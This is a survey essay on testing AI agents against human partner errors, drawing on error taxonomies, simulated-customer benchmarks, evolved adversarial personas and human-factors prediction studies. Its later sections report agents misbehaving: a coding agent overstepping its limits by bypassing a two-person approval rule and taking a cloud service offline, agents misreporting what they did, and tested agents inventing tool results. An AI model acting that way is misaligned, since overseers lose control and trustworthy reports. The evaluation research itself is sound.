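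"Natural" here means similar to 40 recordings of a synthetic person, so the frontier may miss a real patient's tremor or stiffness. The discriminator also evaluates each moment separately, so if every posture looks normal, it can't detect skipped or repeated steps, which are the kind of error taxonomies describe best.

### Partners with human limits

In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) gave simulated partners some of the limits of human perception and movement, and the partners' deviations resulted from those limits. The task was Lunar Lander, a spacecraft landing game. The partner controls the side thrusters and the AI agent controls the main engine, so neither can land alone.

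| Limit | Range across partners |
|---|---|
| Average time to perceive and decide | 80–110 ms |
| Average time to carry out a movement | 60–80 ms |
| Average pause before the next action | 120–150 ms |
| Smallest noticeable change in angle | 4.5–8% |
| Smallest noticeable change in speed | 7–11% |

The delays vary randomly within each game, with occasional long ones to represent lapses of attention. Every press lasts at least 80 ms. Simmons and colleagues took these values from research on human reactions and perception, with some adjustments, such as a minimum threshold for very small changes.

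In a pilot, 20 people played the game alone, and Simmons and colleagues compared them with the simulated players on 22 features of play. On their measure of overall difference, the constrained players were 4.12 from the humans and the unconstrained ones were 7.41 from them. Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times per second, constrained players 1.62 times and unconstrained players 6.12 times. The constraints did not make the time taken to correct a tilt more human. People took 286 ms, while the constrained players took 131 ms, slightly less than the unconstrained ones.

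Simmons and colleagues then trained agents with 45 constrained partners and compared them with agents trained by other methods, including FCP. They tested every agent on new partners of each type.

| Agent's training partners | Score with new partners of the same type | Score with other types |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 203.4 | 266.6 |
| Population-based training | 277.9 | 242.9 |
| FCP | 280.1 | 232.6 |
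| One partner that learned alongside it | 242.7 | 222.7 |

Only the agent trained with constrained partners did better with unfamiliar types, partly because constrained partners were the hardest for every agent. When Simmons and colleagues compared agents on the same unfamiliar partners, their agent performed about as well as those trained with FCP and population-based training. A planned study with 100 people will test whether it outperforms them with humans.

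This method models some of the causes of error (genotypes) and lets them produce the observable errors (phenotypes). It can therefore generate late and clumsy actions without anyone listing them. But the partners never forget a step or misunderstand the goal, so they cover only a small part of Reason's classification.

### Strengths and weaknesses

The table compares the approaches as ways of testing an agent. Its ratings are judgements based on the studies above, because nobody has measured all of these properties on one system.

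| Source of deviations | Interpretability | Realism | Main cost | Unforeseen failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error taxonomy | High, because each deviation has a name | Forms come from studies of people, but frequencies are often guesses | Writing the task model and pass criteria | Finds unexpected reactions to listed errors |
| Hand-written edge cases | High | Depends on the author's judgement | Expert time | Few, unless testers also explore by playing |
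| Copies of recorded players | Low | Good in familiar situations, poor elsewhere | Recording people | Only those that the recorded habits expose |
| Populations | Usually low | Weak | Training many partners | Some, especially clashes of habit |
| Adversaries | Low until someone studies the failure | Depends on the restrictions | New training for each agent tested | Best |
| Constrained partners | Medium, because the causes are known | Partly checked against people | Training partners and finding human data | Some, mostly involving timing and perception |

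The computation and labor each method requires depend on how often developers update the agent. One RIGID frontier took 648 hours of processor time, and a new version of the robot would need a new frontier. A taxonomy suite takes more human effort to build, but testers can rerun it on each version, and a failure then points to a specific regression. Developers could run the taxonomy suite after every change and use the adversary only for major releases. When the adversary finds a failure that a person could plausibly cause, developers can add it to the suite as a permanent test.

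### A direct comparison

No published study appears to have tested the same collaborative agent with both a taxonomy-based suite and an adversarial one. Huck and colleagues came close with the search for hazardous worker behaviour described earlier, but they used the taxonomy to rank sequences within one search rather than to build a separate suite.

A fair comparison would give both methods the same agent, simulator, pass criteria and computing budget. It would count distinct failures instead of failed runs, since an adversary may find the same weakness hundreds of times. People who didn't know which method produced each failure could then judge whether a real user might cause it.

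The overlap between the failures each method finds would be especially useful for estimating how many both have missed. Suppose the taxonomy suite finds 20 distinct failures and the adversary finds 15, with 10 in common, for a total of 25. If the two methods find failures independently, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30, so about five remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. The true number would be higher if both methods tend to miss the same failures, such as those that depend on a person's mistaken belief about the robot.

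Researchers could also retrain one copy of the agent on the taxonomy's failures and another on the adversary's, then test each copy with the other method. If training on the taxonomy's failures made the agent much harder for an adversary to defeat, the taxonomy, which takes fewer resources, might be enough for most development work. Overcooked would be convenient to start with because the game has a short recipe and researchers have already built both unit tests and adversaries for it.

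## Do error taxonomies fit people who instruct software agents?

Error taxonomies fit some of what people do when they instruct software agents. In the cooking game Overcooked, a tester can use the recipe to tell which moves are wrong, but there is no set procedure for asking a shop's software agent to exchange a kettle. The taxonomies still cover a customer who types the wrong order number or forgets to mention something. They barely cover vague requests, small talk and changes of mind, which also make agents fail.

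### How a simulated customer tests an agent

Testers usually have a language model play the customer. This user simulator gets a description of what the customer wants and exchanges messages with the agent, which must follow company policies and has tools to look up and change records. One widely used benchmark, tau-bench, has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The agent succeeds if the final database exactly matches the answer key and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, *Lost in Simulation*, 2026).

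Simulated users are more agreeable than real ones. Seshadri and colleagues found polite phrases such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of simulated users' messages and 20% of real users' messages. Simulated users also asked questions about twice as often.

A cooperative simulator hides failures because the agent never faces the harder parts of the job. If every order number is right, an agent that never checks which item the number belongs to will pass. The choice of simulator also affects the score. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer, the agent's success rate on the retail tasks ranged from 67% to 76%.

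### Where the four error types fit

Suppose a customer has bought two kettles in separate orders. One is faulty, and they want to exchange it for a cheaper model and get the difference on a gift card.

| What the customer does | Error type | Standard they depart from | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types the order number of the working kettle | Slip | The correct order number | Good |
| Forgets to mention the gift card | Lapse | Their own intention | Good, but the agent can't see the intention |
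| Asks to cancel the delivered order, believing the shop allows it | Mistake | The shop's policy | Good |
| Refuses to confirm their address | Violation | The shop's identity check | Good if the shop requires the check |
| Writes "kettle broken" and waits | None | None | Poor |
| Decides halfway through to ask for a full refund | None | None | Poor |
| Chats about tea | None | None | Poor |

The last three rows fit badly because customers have no correct procedure to follow. Hollnagel's phenotypes have the same problem, since a customer who mentions the gift card at the end has not done anything in the wrong order.

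A benchmark partly supplies the missing standard for judging errors by giving the simulator written instructions. If the instructions include a gift card and the simulator doesn't mention it, a tester can record an omission. Real customers have no instruction sheet, so an observer may never learn that they forgot something.

The pass criterion also needs more thought than in the coffee task. In the wrong-order-number case, a reasonable criterion is that the agent names the item before exchanging it, and that the database ends with either the faulty kettle exchanged or nothing changed. Under the usual answer key, only the completed exchange would pass, so an agent that sensibly stopped to check would fail.

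### Four kinds of difficult customer

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a user simulator with four difficult behaviours taken from marketing research on difficult customers, studies of open-ended dialogue, and logs of real conversations with chatbots.

The simulated customer may ask for something the agent has no tool for, such as a window seat when the booking system doesn't offer seat selection. It may go off on a tangent and complain if the agent ignores the tangent. It may grow impatient, and each failure or delay then makes an outburst more likely. It may also send incomplete messages, such as "Book train, 2" or a sentence that breaks off halfway.

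The simulator still has to give the agent all the information it needs, or a failure would not be the agent's fault. Shim and colleagues split each simulated customer's goal into pieces and used a tracker to record which ones the customer had conveyed. If the simulator tried to end the conversation early, the tracker made it supply the remaining pieces. When a message broke off, the tracker marked the lost part as unsent so that the customer would repeat it. A second check kept the customer from leaving while the agent was waiting for a confirmation. Another model then read the finished conversation, and the researchers reran it if anything was missing.

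They tested five language models as agents on tau-bench and on booking tasks from MultiWOZ, an older collection of dialogues about hotels, restaurants, trains and taxis. The table shows the five models' average success rates.

| Customer's behaviour | MultiWOZ | tau-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 61.0% | 29.7% |
| Requests unavailable services | 54.1% | 26.7% |
| Goes off on tangents | 46.6% | 22.7% |
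| Impatient | 55.1% | 26.8% |
| Sends incomplete messages | 49.5% | 27.8% |

Tangents lowered scores the most. The paper reports an average drop of 29.1% relative to each model's score with cooperative customers. That is a drop of about 11 percentage points.

The behaviours caused failures in different ways. When requests were impossible, some agents kept fetching the same documentation until they ran out of steps, and one invented results from tools it had not used. Agents apologised far more to impatient customers, which used up steps without solving the problem. On MultiWOZ, incomplete messages led agents to make up settings that the booking tools did not have.

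GPT-4.1-mini failed more often when customers combined difficult behaviours. It succeeded in 92.7% of MultiWOZ runs with cooperative customers, 89.3% with tangential ones, 88.2% with those who sent incomplete messages, and 76.1% with those who did both. The combined drop of 16.6 points is about twice the sum of the separate drops, so testing one behaviour at a time would have made this agent look much more robust than it was.

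Similarly, a small model trained only on cooperative customers succeeded with 91.6% of cooperative customers but only 61.2% of customers who requested unavailable services. Adding difficult customers to the training data raised the second figure to 85.7% without lowering the first.

However, the tracker also rules out one of the most common human errors, which is forgetting a requirement. It makes sure that every requirement reaches the agent, so these tests can't include a customer who forgets the gift card altogether.

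### Personas that evolve to find failures

A fixed list of behaviours may miss the weaknesses of a particular agent. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore used a method called TIPER to search for difficult customers automatically.

The search starts with the benchmark's default simulated customer. A language model reads some of the agent's conversations with that customer, looks for a weakness, and rewrites the customer's persona to exploit it, for example by having the customer reveal less at a time. The persona can describe general behavior but not details of any one task. If the agent does worse with the new persona, the method checks whether the customer kept to the assigned goal and facts in the failed conversations, and rejects the persona if the customer strayed from them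 too often. After several rounds, Xie and colleagues tested the most damaging persona on tasks not used in the search, excluding any conversations in which the customer had made the task invalid.

GPT-5.4's average score fell in all 12 settings tested, by between 5.8 and 33.7 points. Across seven agents in four domains, the median drop was 22.9 points. The evolved persona lowered GPT-5.4's scores much more than the fixed list of four behaviours from Shim and colleagues. In telecom support, the score fell by 25.3 points with the persona and by at most 14.2 with any of the four behaviours. In retail, the persona lowered the score by 6.8 points, and none of the four behaviours lowered it at all.

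Most of the failures seem genuine. In a blinded check of 150 failed conversations that had passed the automatic checks, human reviewers judged 148 of the tasks valid and found an agent error in 143.

Xie and colleagues paired 139 of GPT-5.4's failed conversations with successful ones on the same tasks, and two judges labelled the customer's behaviour.

| Customer's behaviour | Agent failures that often accompanied it |
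|---|---|
| Adds requests over several messages | Overlooking some of the options, or assuming that a tool is unavailable |
| Gives sparse information | Trusting the customer's report without checking it |
| Leaves an assumption uncorrected | Trusting the customer's report without checking it |
| Asks for one step at a time | Various |
| Refers to things vaguely | Various |
| Bundles several actions together | Various |

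The mix of behaviours varied with the kind of task. Sparse information was the most common in the customer service tasks, at 28%. In a benchmark of delivery, restaurant and travel tasks, requests that arrived bit by bit made up 55%. The study found these behaviours alongside failures but did not test whether they caused them.

The categories in both studies come from dialogue, and neither team started from research on human error. The categories partly overlap with the error taxonomies. Sending a message too soon is a slip, and asking for an impossible service is often a mistake, because the customer has a false belief about what the agent can do. Giving too little information could be a lapse, but many people simply write short messages. Neither set of categories includes the customer who types the wrong order number. TIPER's check would probably reject such a customer because it requires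 the simulator to preserve the facts of the task.

The evolved personas also depend heavily on the model that plays them. Xie and colleagues found the personas using GPT-5.4 as the simulator, then gave them to two other models. In telecom, the drop shrank from 25.3 points to less than 5 with both. Two testers could therefore reach very different conclusions about the same agent if they used the same written persona with different models.

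### What real people did

To compare simulated users with real ones, Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The American participants were either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age bands. Participants in the other countries were aged 18 to 34. Each of the nine groups had about 40 people, except the oldest speakers of African American Vernacular English, who numbered 22.

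Each participant received written instructions for 4 of 18 retail tasks from tau-bench and chatted with an agent running on GPT-4o. The researchers chose the tasks to cover a range of difficulty, measured by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated user.

American participants succeeded in 45.2% of their tasks. On tasks where the agent had failed all five runs with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with these participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. The agent would probably also succeed sometimes on the first group of tasks in a rerun with the same simulator, because an agent can fail five times in a row by bad luck. Speakers of Standard American English succeeded in 50.6% of tasks and speakers of African American Vernacular English in 39.4%. Luck in choosing the tasks can't explain this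 difference, since everyone drew from the same 18.

The table shows the share of conversations in which the agent's actions or answers differed from the answer key in each way.

| Users | Extra action | Missing or wrong information | Missing action | Right action, wrong details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 5.6% | 31.4% | 17.8% | 32.2% |
| US, Standard American English | 9.5% | 16.2% | 18.5% | 25.2% |
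| US, African American Vernacular English | 10.7% | 15.5% | 23.0% | 39.0% |
| India | 7.9% | 20.4% | 18.2% | 33.3% |
| Kenya | 7.8% | 23.6% | 17.2% | 38.5% |
| Nigeria | 10.8% | 21.7% | 22.3% | 33.8% |

The agent took more unnecessary actions with every group of real people than with simulated users, but made fewer errors in the information it gave. These figures don't show whether the agent or the person was at fault. If the agent exchanges the wrong kettle, a comparison with the answer key shows wrong details whether the agent misread the order number or the customer mistyped it.

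Seshadri and colleagues therefore read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who had caused the failure.

| Cause of the failure | Simulated users | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 22 | 11 |
| User | 18 | 28 |
| Both | 1 | 5 |
| Other | 4 | 1 |

Real people caused or helped cause 33 of the 45 failures. The share of failures caused by the user alone was 22 percentage points higher for real people, but with only 45 conversations in each group, the true difference could be from about 2 to 42 points.

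This is the best evidence in these studies that agents need testing with human error. Seshadri and colleagues attribute the users' failures to ambiguity, misunderstandings and following only part of the instructions. They did not sort the failures into slips, lapses and mistakes, though someone could do so from the transcripts. The participants were also carrying out tasks that weren't their own. Someone who wants a gift card is less likely to forget it than someone who reads about it on a sheet of instructions.

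### Simulators calibrated to real users

In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) separate two goals for simulators that are easy to confuse: resembling real users in style and matching the outcomes that real users get from the same agent.

The CUE method converts a recorded conversation with a real person into a set of numbers representing that person's style and behaviour. A second model turns those numbers into written instructions for the simulator, and CUE adds example messages from similar conversations. CUE can also generate new sets of numbers to create users who were not in the recordings.

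Kantharuban and Mueller compared simulators with 483 recorded attempts by people at airline and retail tasks, 61% of which succeeded. The table shows the percentage-point gap between each simulator's success rate and the human rate when the simulator replayed those attempts. PPol evolves personas to make them more humanlike, and RealUserSim extracts personas from real conversations.

| Persona method | Simulator: Llama 3.1 8B | Simulator: GPT-5.4 Mini | Simulator: Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite |
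|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 21 | 9 | 21 |
| PPol | 45 | 22 | 34 |
| RealUserSim | 43 | 11 | 32 |
| CUE | 35 | 9 | 12 |

Of the three persona methods, CUE came closest to the human success rates, but it clearly beat using no persona only with Gemini, and with Llama it was much worse. PPol scored highest on one measure of natural behaviour with both GPT and Gemini, partly because it optimises for the features used in that measure, but its success rates were far from the human ones. A realistic persona can make the simulated customer more or less cooperative than the real person was, which changes the difficulty of the task.

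A tester needs a calibrated simulator to estimate how often an agent will fail with customers, but TIPER's personas are better for finding ways it can fail. The evidence for calibration is still limited. Kantharuban and Mueller tested outcomes against two human studies but did not check whether CUE ranks different agents in the same order as real users would. Replays also start from past conversations, so they do not show that CUE can predict what a person will do next time.

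### Planted errors and simulator faults

Simulators also make errors the tester didn't plan. When testers plant an error, they record it and write a pass criterion to match. For example, if they tell the simulated customer not to mention the gift card, the agent might pass by asking where to send the refund. But if the simulator leaves out the gift card by accident, the agent is still required to refund the gift card, so it fails for ignoring a request it never received.

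Accidental faults are common. Xie and colleagues audited 872 conversations from tau-Trait, a benchmark that gives simulated users traits such as impatience, and found a simulator error that affected the task in 244 of them, or 28%.

*From Conversation to Query Execution* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2025) tries to filter out such faults in a benchmark where agents answer questions from hospital records. The simulated users deliberately start with a vague question, such as asking for recent lab results without naming the tests, and the agent is supposed to ask for details. After each conversation, a second model checks whether the simulated user followed its instructions, and the researchers rerun the conversation if it did not. They report how the faults behind these reruns were distributed, but not how many there were.

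| Simulator fault | Share of faults |
|---|---|
| Left out a condition | 41.8% |
| Ended the conversation too early | 19.5% |
| Did something not in the instructions | 15.6% |
| Broke the rules on style, for example by revealing every goal at once | 15.4% |
| Other | 7.7% |

A person who left out a condition in a real conversation would have had a lapse. The filter is necessary for a fair score, but it removes the conversations in which the simulated user most resembles a forgetful person. Testers who want to include lapses have to add them deliberately and change the answer key to match.

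Even without errors, small differences in wording had a large effect. One agent, o4-mini, solved 96.5% of the simpler tasks at least once in five attempts but only 57.7% all five times. Lee and colleagues had set the agents to respond as consistently as possible and attribute the variation to the simulated user. In one case, an agent dropped the restriction to diabetic patients because the user phrased a follow-up question about age slightly differently, a change that no error taxonomy would list as a deviation.

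Longer tasks give the simulator more chances to go wrong. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 travel-booking tasks with strict instructions about what to try and in what order, such as requesting Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday. One simulator failed to follow the instructions in 137 of the 500 tasks. A language model that reviewed the failures counted 152 cases of drifting from the goal (such as skipping from Monday to Friday), 136 of stopping early, and 16 of mishandling a detail that depended on an earlier booking. Nobody checked its labels against human judgement.

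Teja and colleagues then had the simulator write down after each message what it had tried, what had happened and what to do next. Failed tasks fell from 137 to 34. This helps make the test fair, but they point out that following a script exactly does not make a simulator humanlike, because real users go back and change things.

The way the agent replied also affected the simulator. When the agent named only the task that had succeeded or failed, the simulator without notes followed its instructions in 62.8% of tasks. When the agent repeated the details of each attempt, the figure rose to 92.8%. A benchmark could therefore rank a talkative agent above a terse one because of the simulator's faults. Real people might also lose track less often with an agent that repeats the details, but this experiment included no people.

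### A scientist and a team of agents

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence of the errors people make with agents. At a laboratory in New York State, one scientist directed a team of AI agents that used X-rays to map films of tiny crystals. A lead agent passed the scientist's requests to other agents that ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next measurement and wrote reports. The three sessions included more than 50 hours of active work, and the researchers kept every message.

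A language model then traced each corrected error to whoever had introduced it. Of the 392 errors, the scientist had introduced 21. The lead agent caught 14 of these, the other agents caught 5 and the scientist caught 2. The scientist also caught 55 errors that agents had made or that had no clear origin, often by noticing something odd in a plot.

Luthra and colleagues describe the scientist's errors as mostly slips, misread status or inaccurate estimates. The error types in the table are an interpretation of their examples.

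| What the scientist did | Likely type | Who caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the wrong data folder | Slip | Lead agent |
| Gave a measurement setting that was off by a factor of ten | Slip | Lead agent, with confirmation from the analysis agent |
| Gave the nominal distance between sample and detector, which was inaccurate | Mistake | Analysis agent, using calibration data |
| Said that the team had not collected any data yet | Mistake | Lead agent, from the files on disk |

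All four have a definite right answer, and the taxonomies fit such cases best. The scientist also asked for 23 changes to running experiments, such as a new objective or search area. A test that treated the original plan as the correct procedure would count these changes as deviations, even though the system's purpose was to adapt the experiment.

The sample is one expert working with one set of agents. The audit's labels are also imperfect; two other models each confirmed about four-fifths of the full chains from error to correction. A more serious limitation is that the audit could only count errors that somebody corrected. The agents caught 19 of the scientist's 21 known errors, but their true catch rate could be lower than 90% because the total leaves out any wrong value that went unnoticed.

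Planting errors would give a proper catch rate. In a simulated session, the scientist could plant a total of 20 wrong folders, units and distances and keep a list of them. If the agents caught 15, the estimated rate would be 75%, with a plausible range of about 51% to 91%.

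## Which partner deviations do the taxonomies miss?

Human error taxonomies mostly miss sensible departures from the plan and reactions to something the AI system did. For example, a person may fetch milk themselves because the robot is slow, or use sour milk because the robot said it was fresh. A test suite can cover every category in a taxonomy without including either case.

### Three kinds of coverage

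Testers can measure a test suite's coverage in at least three ways. Category coverage is the share of a taxonomy's categories that the suite exercises. Behaviour coverage is the share of people's real deviations that the suite includes. Failure coverage is the share of the AI system's faults that the suite exposes.

Suppose the developers of the milk-fetching robot write nine tests, one for each of Hollnagel's zero-order phenotypes, using "never stirring" for the omission. Recordings of users show ten kinds of deviation, and the tests cover four of them. The robot has five faults.

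| Fault | Do the nine tests expose it? |
|---|---|
| It never brings milk if the person forgets to stir | Yes |
| It brings milk to a cup of cold water if the person forgets to switch the kettle on | No, because stirring is the only omission tested |
| Its arm hits the person when they fetch the milk themselves | No |
| It adds milk after the person has decided to drink the coffee black | No |
| It says the milk is fresh when it is sour, and the person doesn't check | No |

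The suite has 100% category coverage, 40% behaviour coverage and 20% failure coverage. Applying all nine phenotypes to all six steps would also expose the cold-water fault, raising failure coverage to 40%. Someone who had already seen the other three faults could describe the person's part in them as an intrusion or an omission, but the list alone would probably not have suggested them.

Developers can calculate category coverage exactly, but they can only estimate the other two, for instance by recording users or planting known faults in the system.

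Failure coverage also depends on the pass criterion, because a test can trigger a failure that nobody checks for. *RealCLI* (2026), an evaluation of agents that work with a user through the command line, found that 91.0% of successful runs with a user failed at least one check on collaboration, such as getting authorisation or warning about risks. A tester who looked only at the finished work would have passed all these runs. Reading only the conversation would also miss failures, because the agent passed every applicable check on communication in 53.3% of the cases where the finished work broke a constraint the user had stated.

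### What Bolton's completeness argument establishes

Bolton argues that the task-based taxonomy accounts for all of Hollnagel's phenotypes and all the slips in GEMS.

The argument starts from the task model, whose rules determine when each activity or action may start, repeat or end. Any departure from the model must therefore break at least one rule. Bolton lists the possible ways to break a rule, leaving out a few that make sense for a computer model but not for a person, and adds errors in the values people enter or remember. He then finds at least one entry, or a combination of entries, that reproduces each of Hollnagel's 17 phenotypes and each of the eight kinds of slip in GEMS.

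A repetition occurs when an action starts again immediately after it has finished. Side-tracking, where a person replaces part of one plan with part of another, requires one or more omissions followed by an intrusion from a different task. In a capture slip, such as a tea drinker using a tea bag while making coffee, the conditions for the intruding activity are met but it isn't that activity's turn. This description also partly explains the slip, since the person has noticed the cue for making tea and lost track of their place in the coffee task.

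The argument shows only that the taxonomy covers the categories in the two older lists, though the taxonomy also adds misremembered values and the ways people recover from an error, such as going back or starting again. Bolton infers that the taxonomy should represent most errors people make when carrying out tasks, because the two lists are the leading ones. That inference needs evidence that the lists cover most of what people do. The intrusion category also makes completeness easy to achieve, because any unplanned action counts as an intrusion. Feeding the cat and unplugging the robot would both count, but the category doesn't prompt a tester to try either.

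The argument does not extend to mistakes, which Bolton deliberately left out. If someone uses ground coffee believing it dissolves like instant, a tester could label the result a substitution, but substitutions in the taxonomy come from poor attention, and this one comes from a false belief. To generate mistakes, a tester needs a second task model of what the person believes, as in Barbosa and colleagues' unit converter test.

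Violations raise the same difficulty. The taxonomy can describe an overfilled kettle as pouring for too long, but it attributes the error to information the person failed to attend to. Someone who overfills the kettle on purpose has already read the fill line, so pointing it out to them won't help.

Some tasks have no fixed correct procedure. Bolton acknowledges that task models work best in what the human factors researcher Kim Vicente called "closed" systems, where people have well-defined plans. Vicente's alternative for "open" systems, cognitive work analysis, describes the constraints on the work instead of its steps. For a shop's software agent, a tester could write constraints such as "the order belongs to the customer" and "the refund is no more than the price paid", then generate requests that break them. This would produce some useful tests without a fixed procedure, but no vague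 requests, because those break no constraint.

### Do analysts predict the errors people make?

Researchers can check behaviour coverage more directly by asking analysts to predict errors and comparing the predictions with real ones. Several have done this with SHERPA (Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach), a method developed for the nuclear and petrochemical industries. The analyst breaks a task into steps and classifies each as an action, a retrieval of information, a check, a selection or a communication. Each type has its own list of possible errors, such as "check omitted" or "wrong information communicated", with 24 errors across the five lists. The analyst keeps the errors that seem credible for the step and notes their consequences and possible remedies.

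In *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, Harris, Stanton and colleagues trained eight graduate engineers to use SHERPA. The engineers predicted the errors pilots would make during an automatic landing, and did so again four weeks later. Harris and colleagues compared these predictions with a survey of 46 pilots who flew the same type of aircraft. The most common error, made by 78% of the pilots, was turning the heading knob instead of the speed knob.

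| | All analysts pooled | Individual analysts, second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Errors to be predicted | 57 | 104 |
| Share predicted | 91% | 42% to 94% |
| False alarms | 4 | 27 to 116 |

The pooled result looks excellent but is hard to accept as it stands. Pooling counts an error as predicted if any analyst predicted it, so it should produce at least as many false alarms as the analyst who had the most. Harris and colleagues used different totals for the pooled and individual results without explaining how they relate. They also drew many of the survey questions from the same task analysis the engineers used, so the survey mostly covered errors the analysts were likely to think of.

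The individual results better indicate what a small development team could expect. On the second attempt, the average analyst predicted 65% of the errors, and 47% of all the predictions were false alarms. The analyst who found 94% of the errors predicted more than 200, over half of which no pilot had reported. The correlation between each analyst's two attempts was about 0.7, which Harris and colleagues call moderate. They give no figure for how often different analysts predicted the same errors. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting pilot error*, later compared four prediction methods on a landing task and examined the benefit of using several analysts.

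In *Error by design*, Stanton and Baber used a more independent record of real errors. They watched 75 purchases from a vending machine without the customers' knowledge and saw nine types of error. Three groups of 36 students then predicted the errors of someone buying a chocolate bar. One group had only general training on human error, another also learned SHERPA, and the third also learned TAFEI (Task Analysis for Error Identification). In TAFEI, the analyst compares the person's steps with the machine's states to find possible but unwanted changes of state. Students who learned either method predicted more of the real errors than those with only general training. The SHERPA group predicted more of them than the TAFEI group but also produced more false alarms.

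Stanton and Baber report in *Validating TAFEI* that two experts using TAFEI reached a sensitivity of 0.8 for a London Underground ticket machine. They also cite a 68.6% match between predicted and actual outcomes for another method, CREAM.

These studies show that structured lists help people foresee errors on simple, predictable devices. Stanton and Baber point out that the applications of TAFEI all involved discrete, step-by-step tasks, mostly with one person and one device. In a study of more than 300 interactions with such a device, 90% of the error types appeared within the first 20 interactions, and no new ones appeared after 75. With an adaptive agent, new types of error may keep appearing, because each change in the agent gives people new ways to misunderstand it.

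### Improvisation, shortcuts and changed goals

When a person departs from the plan on purpose, the AI system needs to know why. *OntoPret* (Ellis, Severyn and colleagues, 2025) presents an ontology, a formal vocabulary that a machine can use to reason about such behaviour. In the paper's manufacturing example, a worker collecting parts for a kit with a robot skips a bin. This could be a lapse, a mistake about what the kit needs, or a deliberate violation to save time. The robot might fetch the part, remind the worker or escalate the problem, depending on what it infers.

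OntoPret does not yet make that inference. Ellis and colleagues use a single class, "Deviation", for all three causes and leave the reasoning system to future work. Their rules also make deviation and task-oriented behaviour mutually exclusive, so a worker who skips the bin because the part is already in the kit fits neither class well. Deviation and deception are mutually exclusive too, which makes it hard to represent a worker who skips a step and pretends to have done it.

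Testers can work around this by writing several tests that start with the same visible deviation but have different causes.

| Why the worker skips the bin | What the worker does when asked | What the robot should do next |
|---|---|---|
| They forgot | Goes back for the part | Carry on |
| They think this kit doesn't need the part | Says it isn't needed | Show them the parts list |
| They want to save time | Says to leave it | Fetch the part, or escalate if leaving it out is unsafe |
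| The part is already in the kit | Points to it | Update its record and carry on |

The robot can't know why the worker passes the bin, so in all four tests it should be allowed to ask a short question and be judged on how it uses the answer. An error taxonomy would supply the lapse, the mistake and the violation, but the tester would have to think of the fourth case without it.

Bolton suggests adding common workarounds to the task model so that they count as correct. This is sensible for workarounds an analyst has already seen. But people often improvise because something unexpected has gone wrong, and then neither the analyst nor the AI system has a model of what they are doing.

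A change of goal can look like an error at first. If someone making coffee reaches for a tea bag, they may have slipped or may now want tea. According to Ellis and colleagues, distinguishing among errors, intentional variations and goal changes is an active area of research. A tester could write two scripts that are identical until the tea bag goes into the cup. In the first, the person notices and takes it out. In the second, they put the coffee jar away. A robot that immediately removes the tea bag can pass only the first script, while one that waits or asks can pass both.

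### Overreliance and mode confusion

A person can also fail as a partner by trusting the AI system too much. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes users who approve AI recommendations without properly checking them, often because the output is fluent and confident. SHERPA's "check omitted" fits this if the check is visible, such as opening a file. But someone who clicks "approve" without reading performs the same action as someone who has read every line, so Hollnagel's phenotypes can't distinguish the two.

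In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 public incidents in which deployed agents failed the people around them. In some incidents, people had stopped supervising an agent while it was still working as expected. They also cite older research showing that the better an automated system performs, the less prepared its supervisor is to take over. Overreliance may therefore increase as the AI system improves, so a test suite based on users' behaviour at launch could later simulate users who are more careful than the real ones.

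Overreliance is nevertheless easy to simulate. The tester plants an error in the agent's proposal and has the simulated user approve everything immediately. If the agent proposes to delete the wrong folder, for example, a reasonable pass criterion is that the user can still recover the files. A second approval screen would be a poor safeguard because the user would approve that too.

Mode confusion occurs when a person acts correctly for a mode that the system isn't in. In the survey by Harris and colleagues, 8.7% of pilots had believed they were controlling the angle of descent when the aircraft was in the mode for the rate of descent, or the reverse. In the same survey, 23.9% had at some time failed to check that the heading mode was active.

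Bolton's approach can generate some of these errors if the analyst makes the mode a condition of the action. This requires a short list of modes, which an aircraft has but a software agent may not. An agent's actions can depend on its permissions, its memory and earlier instructions. In a 2025 incident described by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was fixing a bug with an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. A list of user errors would not include asking an agent to fix a bug, because that is an ordinary request. A test could give the agent more access than the user knows about and require it to stay within the task.

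### Errors that the AI system provokes

Recent taxonomies of work with agents classify failures in the interaction or in the agent's conduct, so they can supply causes of human deviations that older taxonomies omit. Wang, Zhu and colleagues sorted their incidents into 12 failure modes, including an agent exceeding what the user had delegated and a user being unable to intervene in time. All 12 occurred both when people took part in every step and when the agent worked largely alone.

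Wang, Zhu and colleagues checked 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 relevant incidents. All 23 fitted the existing modes, which is good evidence that the modes cover incidents of this kind. The sample suggests that the search missed roughly 230 relevant incidents in total. The repositories contain only cases that somebody reported publicly, so they provide little evidence about everyday annoyances.

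Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked for less dramatic failures in 163,487 Reddit posts about agents. They found 23 kinds of "delegation failure", in which an agent departs from the user's expectations of how it should do a task. These include overstepping its authority, misreporting what it did, and using up time without making progress. Reading 120 posts that described failures produced only 17 of these kinds. The other six came from a language model's search of larger samples, and the researchers then reviewed them.

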